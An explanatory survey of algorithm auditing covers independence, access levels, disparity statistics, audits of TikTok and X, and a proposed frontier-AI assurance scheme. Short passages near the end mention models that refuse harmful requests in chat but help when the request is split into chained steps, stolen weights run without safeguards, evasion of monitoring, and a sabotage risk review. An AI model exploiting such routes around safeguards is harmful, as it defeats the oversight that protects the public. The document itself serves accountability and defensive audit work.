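# Organising algorithm audits: methods, auditor independence and the division of audit work

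## What an algorithm audit is

An algorithm audit assesses an automated system against stated expectations, with the aim of holding someone to account for the result. Audited systems include social media feeds, chatbots, software that sorts job applications, and the most capable AI models. Academics, journalists, consultancies, regulators and companies' own staff all carry out audits. Their methods come partly from financial auditing and partly from field studies in which social scientists, from the 1960s on, checked whether American employers and lenders were obeying the new civil rights laws.

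One of the earliest cases involved SABRE, a flight-booking system that American Airlines developed in 1960. Rival airlines noticed that their flights were repeatedly missing from its search results, and they compiled records of the pattern. The US Civil Aeronautics Board opened an investigation in 1983. In testimony that HASTAC's *Auditing AI* (2026) reprints, American's president, Robert Crandall, openly acknowledged the bias, calling preferential display "the competitive raison d'etre for having created the system". Penn Engineering's *Opening AI's Black Box* (2026) recounts that the board eventually banned such "display bias".

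### Audits, tests and impact assessments

Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, define an audit as an independent assessment of an identified target against "articulated expectations", with the explicit or implicit aim of accountability. Independent assessors are "operationally distinct" from the engineers who built the system, though they may work for the same company. The target must be a particular system in use or a close stand-in. For example, one audit of the exam-monitoring product Proctorio tested OpenCV, the open-source software underlying it. A model that researchers trained themselves to illustrate a point does not qualify. The expectations must be stated, but they can be as loose as a set of ethical principles or as exact as a numerical threshold. The definition also excludes papers that measure fairness in the abstract, with no bearing on how anyone's product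 is judged.

*Auditing AI* (MIT Press, 2026), by the Marquand House Collective, defines an audit as a "rigorous and systematic evaluation" of the core claims, expectations or standards that pertain to an AI system (quoted in Diakopoulos, *Auditing AI Behavior*, 2026). Read literally, this definition excludes a careless investigation by outsiders, which Birhane and colleagues would count as an audit, and includes a careful one by the system's own engineers, which they would not. The two definitions differ less in practice, because the collective also treats the auditor's independence as a central concern.

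Definitions also differ on whether an audit needs the company's cooperation. Danaé Metaxa, who co-wrote the book, told Penn Engineering that audits study a system "without direct access to the internals". By contrast, *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) excludes outside studies whose authors lack formal access. Birhane and colleagues' definition covers work done with or without such access.

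An internal test differs from an audit mainly in who runs it. When a product team checks its own work, Diakopoulos prefers to call it an "evaluation" or "assurance" exercise. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* adds that an assessment measures a firm against its own goals, while an audit measures it against third-party standards. Taken strictly, that would exclude much real auditing, since checking a company's claims about itself is a large part of the work. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) include both in their definition, which combines verification of developers' safety and security claims with evaluation against outside standards.

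An impact assessment is broader and more open-ended than an audit. The organisation responsible for the system usually writes it, and it covers what the deployment might do to people and which trade-offs it involves. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes an audit as comparing a product's behaviour with a clearly stated expectation. Canada's federal institutions, for example, complete an impact assessment questionnaire, with 51 questions on risk and 34 on mitigation, before they put an automated decision system into production. An audit of the same system would test whether those answers were true, or whether the system's decisions met a given standard. It would also have to reach an outcome, such as a pass or a fail, that other people could act on.

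### First, second and third parties

Auditors are usually classified by their relationship to the auditee, the company or public body whose system they examine. Internal teams conduct first-party audits, contractors conduct second-party audits, and people with no contractual relationship to the auditee conduct third-party audits. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Harvey and colleagues, 2023) gives examples of each. Amazon abandoned a hiring algorithm in 2018 after an internal review found that it discriminated against women. The consultancy ORCAA audited HireVue, a candidate-screening company, by reading its documentation and interviewing people inside and outside the firm. The news organisation ProPublica, with no contract, analysed a commercial score that predicts reoffending and found that it falsely flagged Black defendants more often than white ones.

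Auditors with closer ties to the company they audit have more access but less credibility. First-party auditors can see almost everything and may be able to get a fault repaired, but their employers seldom publish the findings. Third-party auditors publish freely but struggle to obtain data and, as Birhane and colleagues note, risk retaliation from the company.

Researchers define internal, external and third-party audits differently. After researchers funded by the screening company pymetrics carried out an audit, the company promoted it as a "third-party audit". Many members of the academic community to which the researchers had presented the audit objected in an open letter, partly because of these differences in terminology. The same problem arises when a large platform hires an accounting firm for the yearly independent audit under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.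 Costanza-Chock and colleagues would class the firm as a second-party auditor. Birhane and colleagues would call it internal because it has a contract with the platform, while Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, would call it external because it is a separate organisation. Raji and colleagues allow "third party" to include an ostensibly independent body that the company itself engages. Readers therefore learn little from a claim that a system has passed a third-party audit unless they know the auditor's contract and payment arrangements.

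### Kinds of access

What an auditor can find out also depends on the access the auditee or the law allows. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) distinguish four kinds of access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*.

| Access | What the auditor can do | A question it can help answer |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs and read the outputs | Does a CV score lower under a woman's name? |
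| Grey-box | Also see some internal information, such as the probabilities behind an output | How close was the system to a different answer? |
| White-box | Inspect weights, activations and gradients, and train the model further | Does a harmful ability reappear after a little extra training? |
| Outside-the-box | Read training data, code, documentation and internal test results | What did the developers tell the system to maximise? |

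Each input an auditor sends is a query. A company may limit the number of queries, and this limit is the auditor's query budget. Cen and Alur compare black-box access to crash-testing a car, and access to the model's weights to both crash-testing the car and inspecting every component.

Outside-the-box material is a different sort of evidence, and having more of it does not necessarily give an auditor a clearer view of the model. The same training data can produce models that behave differently, so an auditor who has only the data cannot tell what the finished system does. The records can still explain a great deal. Around 2017, Facebook's feed-ranking formula gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like", and the company's own data scientists later found that posts that drew the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. Anyone who read the formula early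 on could have asked Facebook to justify that weighting.

### From target to evidence

Most audits follow a similar sequence, whoever performs them. The auditor first picks a target and a criterion for judging it, which may be a rule, a threshold or a claim. The target may be a model, the product around it or the whole organisation, and the audit may happen before release, after it or both. Choosing the criterion is often the most contested part. In the United States, a proposed formula called LYFT (Life Years from Transplant) would have helped decide which patients received kidneys first. Auditors measured its disparities by age, gender, geography and race, and according to HASTAC, the results forced a debate about who deserves the chance of a longer life.

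A vague criterion can make an audit meaningless. In *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026) studied a standard for auditing software that interprets DNA samples in US criminal cases. Its drafters wanted laboratories to restrict the software's use wherever tests showed failures, but the standard often required laboratories only to "address" or "consider" a matter. All five audit reports in the study could count as compliant, though none set such restrictions.

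Next the auditor secures access, through a contract, a legal power or an ordinary user account, and collects evidence. Records of past decisions show the system in real use, but they often lack information the auditor needs, such as the applicants' sex or race. The auditor can fill those gaps, and test situations that have not yet arisen, by designing inputs, but the results then depend on that design. Metaxa's group at the University of Pennsylvania used this method to audit chatbots. The researchers compiled abortion law across the 50 US states, collected thousands of replies to questions that real people might ask, and scored the replies against the law. Average accuracy was around 78%, but it was 44% for North Dakota and 99% for Vermont.

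### Measuring a difference between groups

Auditors analyse the evidence to reach a finding. To test for discrimination, they mostly use two simple measures. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of two groups that receive a favourable decision, and n₁ and n₂ the groups' sizes.

Demographic parity gap = |p₁ − p₂|

Impact ratio = lower rate ÷ highest rate

Suppose a hiring tool selects 60 of 200 men and 40 of 200 women. The selection rates are 0.30 and 0.20, which gives a gap of 0.10 and an impact ratio of 0.67 (0.20 ÷ 0.30). That ratio is below the 0.80 threshold of the four-fifths rule, a convention in US hiring. *Code & conduct* (Groves, 2024) explains that, under this rule, a ratio below 0.80 is a sign of disparate impact, an unacceptable exclusionary effect whatever the employer intended.

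The two measures can disagree. With selection rates of 0.90 and 0.80, the gap is still 0.10, but the ratio is 0.89, so the tool satisfies the rule. With rates of 0.03 and 0.02, the ratio is again 0.67, but the gap is only 0.01.

Both figures also carry sampling error, because the 400 applicants are only a sample of the people whom the tool will judge. The standard error of the gap, a measure of how far it would typically vary from one sample to the next, is:

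√[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

Here that comes to √(0.00105 + 0.00080), or about 0.043. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 0.02 to 0.18, so the evidence points to a real gap but leaves its size very uncertain. Halving the standard error takes four times as many people, so with only 50 people per group and the same rates, it doubles to about 0.086. The interval then runs from −0.07 to 0.27, and the audit cannot rule out a gap of zero or a gap of 0.25.

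The impact ratio is even less certain. By the usual approximation, its 95% interval in the larger sample is roughly 0.47 to 0.94, so the true ratio could be above or below 0.80.

A result that is not statistically significant therefore does not prove compliance. Cen and Alur make this point by treating the audit as a hypothesis test, in which the auditor starts from a presumption and abandons it only on strong evidence. Suppose the criterion tolerates a gap of up to 0.05. The measured gap in the larger sample exceeds that by 0.05, which is little more than one standard error and too little to overturn either presumption at the customary 5% level. On the same data, an auditor who presumes compliance has to pass the tool, while one who presumes a violation has to fail it. If the tool passes by default, the company also has an incentive to hand over as little data as it can. Repeated testing,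 by contrast, raises the risk of false alarms. An auditor who runs twenty separate comparisons on a perfectly fair system, each at the 5% level, should expect about one.

### Answer, report and follow-up

Many auditors let the auditee reply before publication. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a structured opportunity to correct factual errors, with safeguards against pressure to change the conclusions. An outside auditor may skip this step or never tell the company that an audit is under way.

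The audit report should let readers judge how much to trust the finding. *Audit Cards* (2025) lists six things to state and justify: the auditor's identity, the scope, the method, the access to resources, the integrity of the process and the arrangements for review. Most existing reports omit crucial information, including conflicts of interest and the level of access. Brundage and colleagues would add a level of assurance, meaning how much confidence the auditor claims in the conclusion. They accept a redacted public version as long as the board and executives, and in some cases regulators, receive the full one.

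An audit also includes follow-up. Jin and colleagues treat the analysis as one part of a wider process in which the auditee has to act on the findings or face consequences. Because a company can change a model or the software around it at any time, a finding may become misleading within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each finding to come with conditions of validity and to lapse when those conditions no longer hold.

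### The choices that divide the field

People who accept this whole sequence still disagree about how to organise it, including who should audit and how much access the auditor should have. The people closest to a system understand it best but have the most to lose from a bad result. Each increase in access reveals more to the auditor, but also exposes more of the company's secrets and its users' data.

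People also disagree about who should appoint and pay auditors, and older industries offer no single model to copy. Raji and colleagues compared audit schemes in fields such as finance, health care and environmental protection. Public agencies inspect nursing homes, while private parties test children's toys, and whether the auditor is public or private typically determines whether the auditee pays. One firm can take responsibility for the whole audit, or several contributors can each examine a part and perhaps pool their queries.

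Lastly, somebody has to act on the result, whether the company, a regulator, a court or the public. New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of automated hiring tools and obliges employers to publish the results, but it does not itself oblige them to stop using a biased tool.

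## The case for auditing from outside, without the company's consent

Many academics, journalists and civil society groups hold that the most trustworthy auditor needs nothing from the auditee. A contractor may want the company's business again, and an employee works for the people a bad result would embarrass. Someone who opens an ordinary account and records what the system returns has neither conflict of interest, and the company cannot choose that person's question or edit the report.

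In *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024) argue that Europe needs outside audits alongside those that EU law already requires. They warn that contracted auditors may cater to their clients' interests. They add that a conformity assessment checks a system against a specification, while outside investigators look for harm, which the specification may not cover. Their examples include a welfare-fraud system in Rotterdam that frequently labelled immigrants as fraudsters.

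The methods owe much to *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014), which adapted civil-rights field studies to online platforms. Those on housing estimated how common discrimination was among landlords in general, whereas an audit of a search engine concerns one company, often a dominant one. Sandvig and colleagues therefore expected the work to resemble investigative reporting and to meet "organized and powerful corporate opposition". They did not include a design in which the auditor questions the company, since a company that was breaking the law would be unlikely to admit it.

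### The research designs

Sandvig and colleagues described five audit designs. In *Problematic Machine Behavior*, Bandy (2021) used a slightly different set of five to sort 62 published audits. Search engines were the most common target, with 25 studies.

In a code audit, the auditor obtains the program and reads it. American regulators made something like this possible for SABRE in 1984, when they gave anyone the right to request the criteria for ordering flights and the weight of each. Sandvig and colleagues doubted that the approach would work on modern platforms, because companies treat their code as a trade secret and publishing it in full would help spammers. Even Reddit, which published its ranking code, withheld the part that protects its voting system from bots. Reading the code may not show how a program behaves, because that depends on the data it processes. Expert programmers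 who read Reddit's public code disagreed sharply about what one part of it did, and some ran data through it to find out.

Scraping means sending a system repeated automated requests and storing the responses. A journalist at *The Atlantic* requested one Netflix address after another and counted 76,897 micro-genres, among them "Visually-striking Foreign Nostalgic Dramas". Scraping suits information that is already public. But the auditor does not randomly assign anyone to different conditions, so it is hard to infer what caused the results.

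A sock puppet is a computer program that impersonates a user. Auditors build the accounts themselves, so they can make two that differ in a single trait, much as discrimination researchers send employers identical CVs under different names. They can also study subjects that real people may not want to discuss, such as poverty or HIV status. The drawback is deception, since the auditor feeds false data into a working system. Bandy uses the term "carrier puppet" for a simulated user whose actions may affect real people. For example, an auditor might buy two advertisements, aim both at the same audience and compare how many men and women see each one. This audit can affect real people because they see the ads.

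In a crowdsourced audit, real people run the tests. Sandvig and colleagues considered this the most promising design, largely because they thought in 2014 that American computer-misuse law made it safer to pay people to run tests than to write a program that imitated users. Volunteers can also do this work. Customers of the travel site Priceline, for example, pooled their hotel bids on another website and came to suspect that the "average bid" Priceline displayed as advice was false.

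People can also donate records of what they saw in normal use, which Sandvig and colleagues called a noninvasive user audit. This captures real behaviour without disturbing the platform. Screenshots and browser plug-ins work better than questionnaires because memory is unreliable. The sample must also include enough people from each group of interest. If poorer users receive worse search results, the auditor still has to work out which of the many differences between them and richer users is responsible.

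### A sock-puppet audit of TikTok, step by step

*The DSA's Blind Spot* (Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues, 2026) used sock puppets to test the Digital Services Act (DSA) rule that forbids platforms to show minors advertisements based on profiling. The DSA defines an advertisement as something the platform is paid to promote, so the rule does not apply if a brand pays an influencer to praise a product and TikTok receives nothing for promoting the video. The researchers checked whether TikTok's feed matched either kind of promotion to minors' interests.

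The auditors built the accounts in pairs. One account in each pair gave an age of 16 or 17 and the other 20 or 21, a gap small enough to limit differences in generational taste. Both accounts had the same gender, location and interest in either beauty, fitness, gaming or politics. The auditors routed all traffic through German internet connections so that EU law clearly applied.

A new account has no history, so each one spent a day building a history of interest in its topic. It searched for the topic, watched matching videos to the end, and liked and bookmarked them. Training stopped once the account had watched 25 relevant videos or assessed 51 candidates. A language model decided whether a video matched from its title and description, and had earlier been 95–98% accurate at this task.

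Each account then spent an hour a day for ten days in December 2025 on TikTok's recommended feed, engaging with matching videos and skipping the rest. The two accounts in each pair ran at the same time, so time of day could not explain any difference between them.

A second model examined three frames from every video and sorted the videos into four groups: formal advertisements, promotions that the creator had labelled, promotions without a label, and everything else. Two researchers checked a sample of 113 videos and judged the model right in 90.3% and 88.5% of cases. The two politics accounts had drifted into AI-generated satire and disputes in Pakistan. The model handled this content badly and people also found it hard to label, so the team dropped both accounts. This left six accounts and 7,095 videos, of which 1,346 contained some form of advertising.

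Some beauty promotions reach everyone, whatever they watch. The researchers therefore subtracted a baseline:

Profiling effect = share of an account's ads that match its interest − share of ads on that topic among accounts of the same age group with other interests

The minor interested in beauty was shown 148 creator promotions, of which 136 (91.9%) concerned beauty, compared with 5 of 89 (5.6%) for the other two minors. The difference, 86.3 percentage points, is the profiling effect. It was 83.7 points for the fitness account and 93.2 for the gaming account. For formal advertisements shown to adults, whom platforms may lawfully profile, the effect was only 10.4 to 16.4 points.

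Labelling errors cannot easily explain differences this large, but the differences do not prove that TikTok singled out minors. The adult accounts had effects of 60 to 87 points for the same creator promotions, so the main contrast is between types of advertising. A feed that has learned to show beauty videos will probably show beauty promotions too, and the measure cannot distinguish this from deliberate targeting of the promotions. This does not undermine the researchers' legal argument, because they object to the result for minors whatever its cause.

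The other conclusion, that TikTok obeyed the rule on formal advertisements, has weaker support. The three minors saw only 28 such advertisements between them, and three of the seven shown to the gaming account were about gaming. A sample that small could easily miss a moderate violation. Each combination of age and interest also had only one account.

Other audits have guarded against noise in different ways. *Empire Amplifier* (2026), an audit of YouTube run from Kyrgyzstan, used each sock puppet only once so that nothing carried over from one run to the next. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) trained 25 accounts to be left-leaning or right-leaning, checked that TikTok's recommendations reflected the intended leaning, and excluded accounts that still failed after retraining.

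Outside audits can also be large. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports 323 experiments. An earlier version of the study, *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (Kaufman, Rahwan and Zaki, 2025), covers about 394,000 video views by accounts in Texas, New York and Georgia. Accounts that started with Republican content received about 11.8% more recommendations aligned with their party than accounts that started with Democratic content.

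### Reading X's published code

Code audits are rare. A 2025 review of 176 auditing studies found only one whose authors had inspected source code. X, formerly Twitter, gave auditors an unusual opportunity by publishing much of its recommendation code in 2023 and a major update in September 2025. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) used the updated version to find out how much an outsider could learn from the code.

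The release contains about 615,000 lines, too many to read in full, so the two researchers worked backwards from what the user sees. They first listed the components that X described as live or new. Next they found the code that assembles the timeline and followed its connections to each component, setting aside anything the current pipeline never calls. They traced every remaining signal to its origin and recorded a dead end wherever the trace reached something missing from the release. Finally, they graded each component by how much of it an auditor could inspect.

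| Grade | What an auditor can establish | Example from X |
|---|---|---|
| Fully inspectable | How the component behaves | The rule that removes posts more than 48 hours old |
| Parameter-dependent | What the code does, but not how strongly | The 30 ranking weights, all set to 0.0 in the release |
| Interface only | That a decision takes place, and which signals come out of it | The labels that X's language model, Grok, attaches to posts |
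| Opaque | That something with this name exists | The list of "evergreen" posts, which gain extra routes into feeds |

Bekavac and Mayer followed one imaginary post: a reply by a paying subscriber, scored for someone who does not follow the author. They could see that the reply had to be less than 48 hours old and that, at the default settings, two reductions of a quarter each would cut its score to 0.5625 of the original (0.75 × 0.75). But they could not see how the original score was calculated, because an external model predicts 15 kinds of engagement, such as likes and replies, and the system combines the predictions using weights that X sets outside the published code.

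The code's history was more informative about paid reach. In 2023, if an author had a blue checkmark, which anyone could buy, the program multiplied their posts' scores by four for followers and by two for everyone else. By 2025 those multipliers had been removed or were in code that no longer ran. The checkmark is still one of many inputs to the ranking model, so it may raise or lower a post's score, but nobody outside X can tell by how much.

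Grok has made the system harder to audit. When X switches on the Grok layer, each post receives 13 annotations, including whether it is spam or low quality and which way it leans politically. According to a comment in the code, the political label is used only for metrics and does not affect recommendations. Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release that contradicts this. But the release does not define "spam" or the political categories, and the code can log how many left-leaning and right-leaning posts each user saw. It is not known whether any unreleased service uses those counts.

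The audit recorded 13 dead ends, including the ranking models, the weights and Grok's instructions, which together decide most of what users see. The researchers also found 36 references to missing parameters in leftover 2023 code. These looked like more dead ends until the researchers checked and found that the current pipeline didn't use that code. Without the check, they would have reported on mechanisms that X had already retired.

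These findings concern the published code, and outsiders cannot confirm that X runs it. Bekavac and Mayer also did not analyse the rewritten version that X published in January 2026. The audit is mainly useful for making later requests precise. An investigator can now ask X for the scores of otherwise identical posts with and without the checkmark, which is much harder to evade than a general request for transparency.

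### Behavioural tests and document-based audits

The accounting firms that carry out yearly audits under the DSA work differently from behavioural testers. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík et al., 2026) compares the two approaches using four of the first published audit reports, which cover EY's audits of YouTube, Facebook and Instagram and KPMG's audit of TikTok.

The firms followed an assurance standard with roots in financial auditing. They inspected documents and samples of code, interviewed managers and observed procedures. These methods work well for accounting controls, which normally keep working from one day to the next. But a recommender system keeps retraining on new data, so auditors who check it on one day learn little about how it behaves during the rest of the year.

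The auditors also interpreted the same rules differently. One rule gives users a way to change how a platform selects their content. YouTube's auditors compared recommendations before and after changing the settings. Facebook and Instagram's auditors confirmed that the option existed and was easy to reach. KPMG reported that it could not obtain enough evidence to establish that TikTok's options had worked throughout the period.

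Another rule applies when a platform knows "with reasonable certainty" that a user is a minor. Meta's auditors took this to mean the user's stated age. YouTube's auditors said they had validated the sorting of minors from adults "with reasonable accuracy", but published no accuracy figures. Solarova and colleagues noticed that TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditors admitted the limits of their evidence, while YouTube and Meta passed with evidence that was no stronger. Readers therefore cannot tell whether a platform got a worse verdict because it performed worse or because its auditors were more candid.

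Auditors who test a system's behaviour don't have to rely on the company's description of it, which can be wrong. Solarova and colleagues cite an earlier audit of the explanations TikTok gives for its recommendations. TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34% of the videos shown to accounts that had never posted a comment.

The group would keep document-based audits, because simulated users cannot assess a company's security practices or governance. It also concedes that behavioural audits need new software for each platform, that simulated users behave unlike real people, and that other researchers have struggled to replicate such audits. The comparison is limited because Solarova and colleagues saw only the public versions of the reports, and confidential annexes may describe more technical work. They also build behavioural audits, so they are not neutral judges.

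One of their proposals has the problem of the default verdict that Cen and Alur describe, except that the presumption is now against the company. They sketch a test of the rule on minors in which they would conclude that profiling occurs unless minors see significantly fewer personalised advertisements than adults.

### Causes, and a system that keeps changing

Critics object that outsiders can see effects but not causes. Two accounts may receive different videos because of the trait under study, a small difference in what they watched earlier, or chance. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) eliminated differences in viewing history by recording the data that one TikTok account sent to the company's servers and replaying it from new accounts. To check the method, they compared the next 200 recommendations for an original account, four clones and three fresh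 accounts. The clones' recommendations were statistically indistinguishable from the original's and included far more cooking videos than those of the fresh accounts.

The researchers could then change one behaviour at a time. They compared clones of an account that had watched cooking videos. Cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for clones that kept watching such videos, 16% for those that skipped them and 4.75% for those that marked them "Not Interested". The share for the "Not Interested" clones did not differ significantly from that for accounts with no interest in cooking.

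The effect did not always last. In all five runs, accounts that had skipped cooking videos and then started watching them again received significantly more of them than accounts that kept skipping. The same happened in four of five runs for fitness and two of five for sports betting.

These experiments show that a user's action caused a change in the feed, but not which component was responsible or why the company built it that way. Bekavac and Mayer propose combining the two kinds of evidence. Another team's sock-puppet audit had found a right-leaning bias in the default timelines of new X accounts during the 2024 election. Black-box access alone cannot show whether that bias came from the pool of candidate posts, the ranking weights or the paid checkmark, but someone with the full code and settings could investigate.

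The next objection is that the system may change the day after the audit. In March 2023 Elon Musk said that X's algorithm would change every 24 to 48 hours, yet the public repository has had only two substantive updates since its first release. Solarova and colleagues report that some explanatory features they studied on TikTok disappeared before they finished writing.

Outside auditors can reply that software makes repetition easier. They can run a sock-puppet study for weeks, or repeat it after a company announces a repair, to see whether the repair lasts. An old finding also remains evidence of what the company did at the time, which matters when the purpose is to hold it to account. But the tools are fragile. To clone accounts, Kaplan and colleagues had to get around the encryption safeguards in TikTok's app and reproduce the security codes attached to each request. TikTok could probably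 break that method with an update.

### Terms of service and the right to data

Outside auditors may be able to start without the company's permission, but the company can still obstruct them. Platforms' terms of service commonly prohibit fake accounts and automated collection, and a company can ban the accounts or sue. In the United States, researchers also feared prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which makes unauthorised access to a computer a crime. One of Sandvig's co-authors received legal advice that scraping was almost certainly illegal. The group thought it perverse that researchers in the 1970s could lie to landlords and waste their time to expose discrimination, while those who ran the same study by computer risked prison.

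The criminal risk has since shrunk. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal district court held that merely breaking a consumer website's terms of service is not a crime under the act. The ruling did not stop companies from closing accounts or bringing civil claims.

European law goes further and gives researchers a right to data. Under Article 40(4) of the DSA, vetted researchers can obtain non-public data that they need to study systemic risks, such as threats to elections or to minors. The provision does not mention source code, though Bekavac and Mayer see nothing in it that excludes code. Article 40(12) covers public data. Solarova and colleagues relied on it for their TikTok audit because, by their own reading, it permits researchers to breach terms of service when they study systemic risks.

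The European Commission has penalised one platform, X, over researcher access. In December 2025 it fined the company €120 million for breaches involving researchers' access to data, its advertising repository and the misleading design of its paid checkmark. Platforms therefore know that obstructing researchers can be costly, but the fine does not by itself give auditors any data.

Hartmann and colleagues consider the DSA's right to data access too narrow and want it extended to campaign groups and investigative journalists. They also criticise the EU's AI Act for giving outside researchers no comparable access, and call for such access at least for the systems the act classes as high-risk.

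A right to data also brings back some of the dependence that outside auditors set out to avoid. A company that controls the data can pressure the people who ask for it. Bekavac and Mayer acknowledge a similar weakness in their own audit, which was possible only because X chose to publish its code. A legal duty to disclose reduces this dependence, but only if a regulator enforces it.

A safe harbour would protect auditors from liability without obliging the company to hand anything over. Sandvig and colleagues called for an exception to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for audits in the public interest. They also asked scholarly associations to stop treating a company's terms of service as binding on researchers, and to weigh the benefits of each study against its harms. They would excuse deception only when the knowledge at stake is important enough to justify it. In one deceptive study in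 2001, a business professor at Columbia University sent New York restaurants invented complaints of food poisoning to study customer service, and the owners of two dozen of them sued.

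## The case for a licensed auditing profession

A sock-puppet account can record what a platform recommends, but not who can copy a company's model weights or whether managers overruled a safety team before a release. Companies often have good reasons to keep such information secret, and interpreting it takes expertise. Supporters of a licensed auditing profession would give private auditors access to this information, hold them to common standards, and have them publish conclusions that customers, investors and the public could rely on.

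The model for a licensed profession is financial auditing. As Fathom recounts in *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, American investors had no standard way to check companies' claims about their finances before the Securities Acts of 1933 and 1934. Shared accounting principles, licences for accountants and, much later, an oversight board gave them one. Fathom sponsored SB 813, a California law on the independent assessment of AI, so it is not a neutral observer.

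Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors to government ones mainly because governments struggle to recruit enough specialists and to keep up with new models. Another reason is to avoid concentrating power over AI in one institution. In their plan, governments would still set minimum requirements, accredit the auditors and penalise negligent audits.

### An assurance engagement, step by step

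In an assurance engagement, an auditor compares a system with a set of criteria and tells readers how far they can rely on the result. The audit firm BABL AI has worked this way under New York City's Local Law 144 since 2022, and its staff describe the method in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*.

BABL's auditors begin by translating the law into criteria precise enough that they can decide from evidence whether a company meets each one. For Local Law 144, they use 14. Eight concern the statistical analysis of disparate impact, the only analysis the law explicitly requires. BABL added three on governance and three on risk assessment because it considers statistics alone a poor guide to discrimination. One of these added criteria requires that whoever is accountable for bias have real influence over changes to the product.

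The engagement then has five steps:

1. The auditor scopes the system, through a questionnaire or interviews, to learn how it works and whether anyone has tested it for bias.
2. The company submits documents for each criterion. The auditor can request more, or interview staff, before forming a provisional opinion.
3. The auditor verifies the evidence, for instance by reading communication logs or watching an employee rerun the bias calculation.
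4. The auditor publishes a report with the result for each criterion, the overall outcome and a formal opinion. The company may see it first to correct factual errors.
5. The system receives a certificate that states whether it passed.

In what BABL calls indirect verification, the company runs the bias test and the auditor checks the work. In a direct assessment, the auditor runs the test, which protects better against rubber-stamping but is slow for a company with dozens or hundreds of algorithms.

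Checking someone else's calculation still takes judgement. Suppose again that a hiring tool selects 60 of 200 men and 40 of 200 women, and that the employer then hires 20 of the men and 18 of the women. The impact ratio is 0.67 if a favourable outcome means selection by the tool, but 0.90 (0.09 ÷ 0.10) if it means getting the job, which clears the four-fifths threshold. A company has an obvious reason to prefer the higher figure. BABL's criteria require the company to justify its choice, and the auditor has to decide whether the justification is good enough.

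Several auditors can share an engagement, but they need to talk to each other. For example, if the risk assessment shows that recruiters mostly contact candidates on the first page of results, the auditor checking the statistics should ask whether the company's measure takes page position into account.

Financial auditors choose among four types of opinion, including a "disclaimer", in which they explain why they are giving no opinion. AI auditing has no settled equivalent, and the DSA allows only positive, positive with comments, and negative opinions. When KPMG audited TikTok, a disclaimer would have suited the rules on which it could not get enough evidence.

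### Why audit the whole company

A bias audit under Local Law 144 concerns one hiring tool. Brundage and colleagues think an audit of a single system is too narrow for frontier AI, by which they mean general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best available. They would have auditors examine four kinds of risk:

- deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks
- unintended behaviour by AI systems
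- theft of models or data, and tampering with them
- harms that emerge from how people interact with AI, such as emotional dependence

They compared this list with the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public record of AI failures, and found that the list covered every case involving both a frontier system and very significant harm. The scheme leaves out slower changes to society, such as people losing skills they have handed over to AI. It is also meant for companies that keep their model weights private, since anyone can copy and alter a model whose weights are public.

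The argument for auditing the company rests on what Brundage and colleagues call abstraction errors, in which an auditor treats a correct finding about a part as a finding about the whole. They describe four ways this can happen.

*Portfolio blindness* means examining the most visible product while overlooking a riskier one. For example, a developer may have a well-controlled public chatbot and an internal research model with much broader permissions.

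*Configuration drift* is a change in the software around the model after the audit, such as a new tool or a looser filter.

Safe components can also form an unsafe system. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat window may still help with it inside software that chains many small steps together. Conversely, strong controls can keep the risk from a worrying model low.

A *boundary mismatch* arises when a company protects its product better than its secrets. Thieves who copy a model's weights can run it without the public version's safeguards. At least two frontier developers have had research secrets stolen.

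Auditors would study computing hardware and governance alongside the models. A company that cannot say what its chips were used for may not understand its own activities, or may be hiding a training run. Governance evidence helps auditors judge the other evidence, because a safety document is easier to assess when they know who wrote it and what incentives the writers faced.

Such audits expose a great deal of confidential material. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already show secrets to outsiders during mergers, using isolated "clean rooms" and reviewers who take no part in commercial decisions. AI auditors could likewise work on the company's premises or on monitored devices, with penalties for leaks.

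### Four levels of assurance

A three-week test justifies less confidence than a three-year inspection. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ mainly in how much the auditor has to take on trust. They stress that their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Typical length and estimated cost | What the auditor takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Most of what the company says, including that practice matches the documents and that no relevant system is missing |
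| AAL-2, moderate | Several months; about $1 million or more | That the samples represent the rest, and that the company is not actively deceiving anyone |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | That the monitoring equipment works as intended, and that at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | That nobody has a completely new method of evasion or can break well-studied cryptography |

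Suppose a company says that its model cannot reliably help anyone carry out a new kind of cyberattack. At AAL-1, the auditor queries several versions of the model, with the safety filters on and off, and reads its intermediate reasoning. The auditor also interviews key staff and reviews a limited set of internal documents. These checks should expose an ability that standard tests bring out, or a glaring contradiction between the company's policies and its documents, but they could easily miss an ability that only an expert can elicit. The auditor could fairly conclude that it found no evidence of the ability in three weeks of testing. Brundage and colleagues count the evaluation organisation METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first audits at this level.

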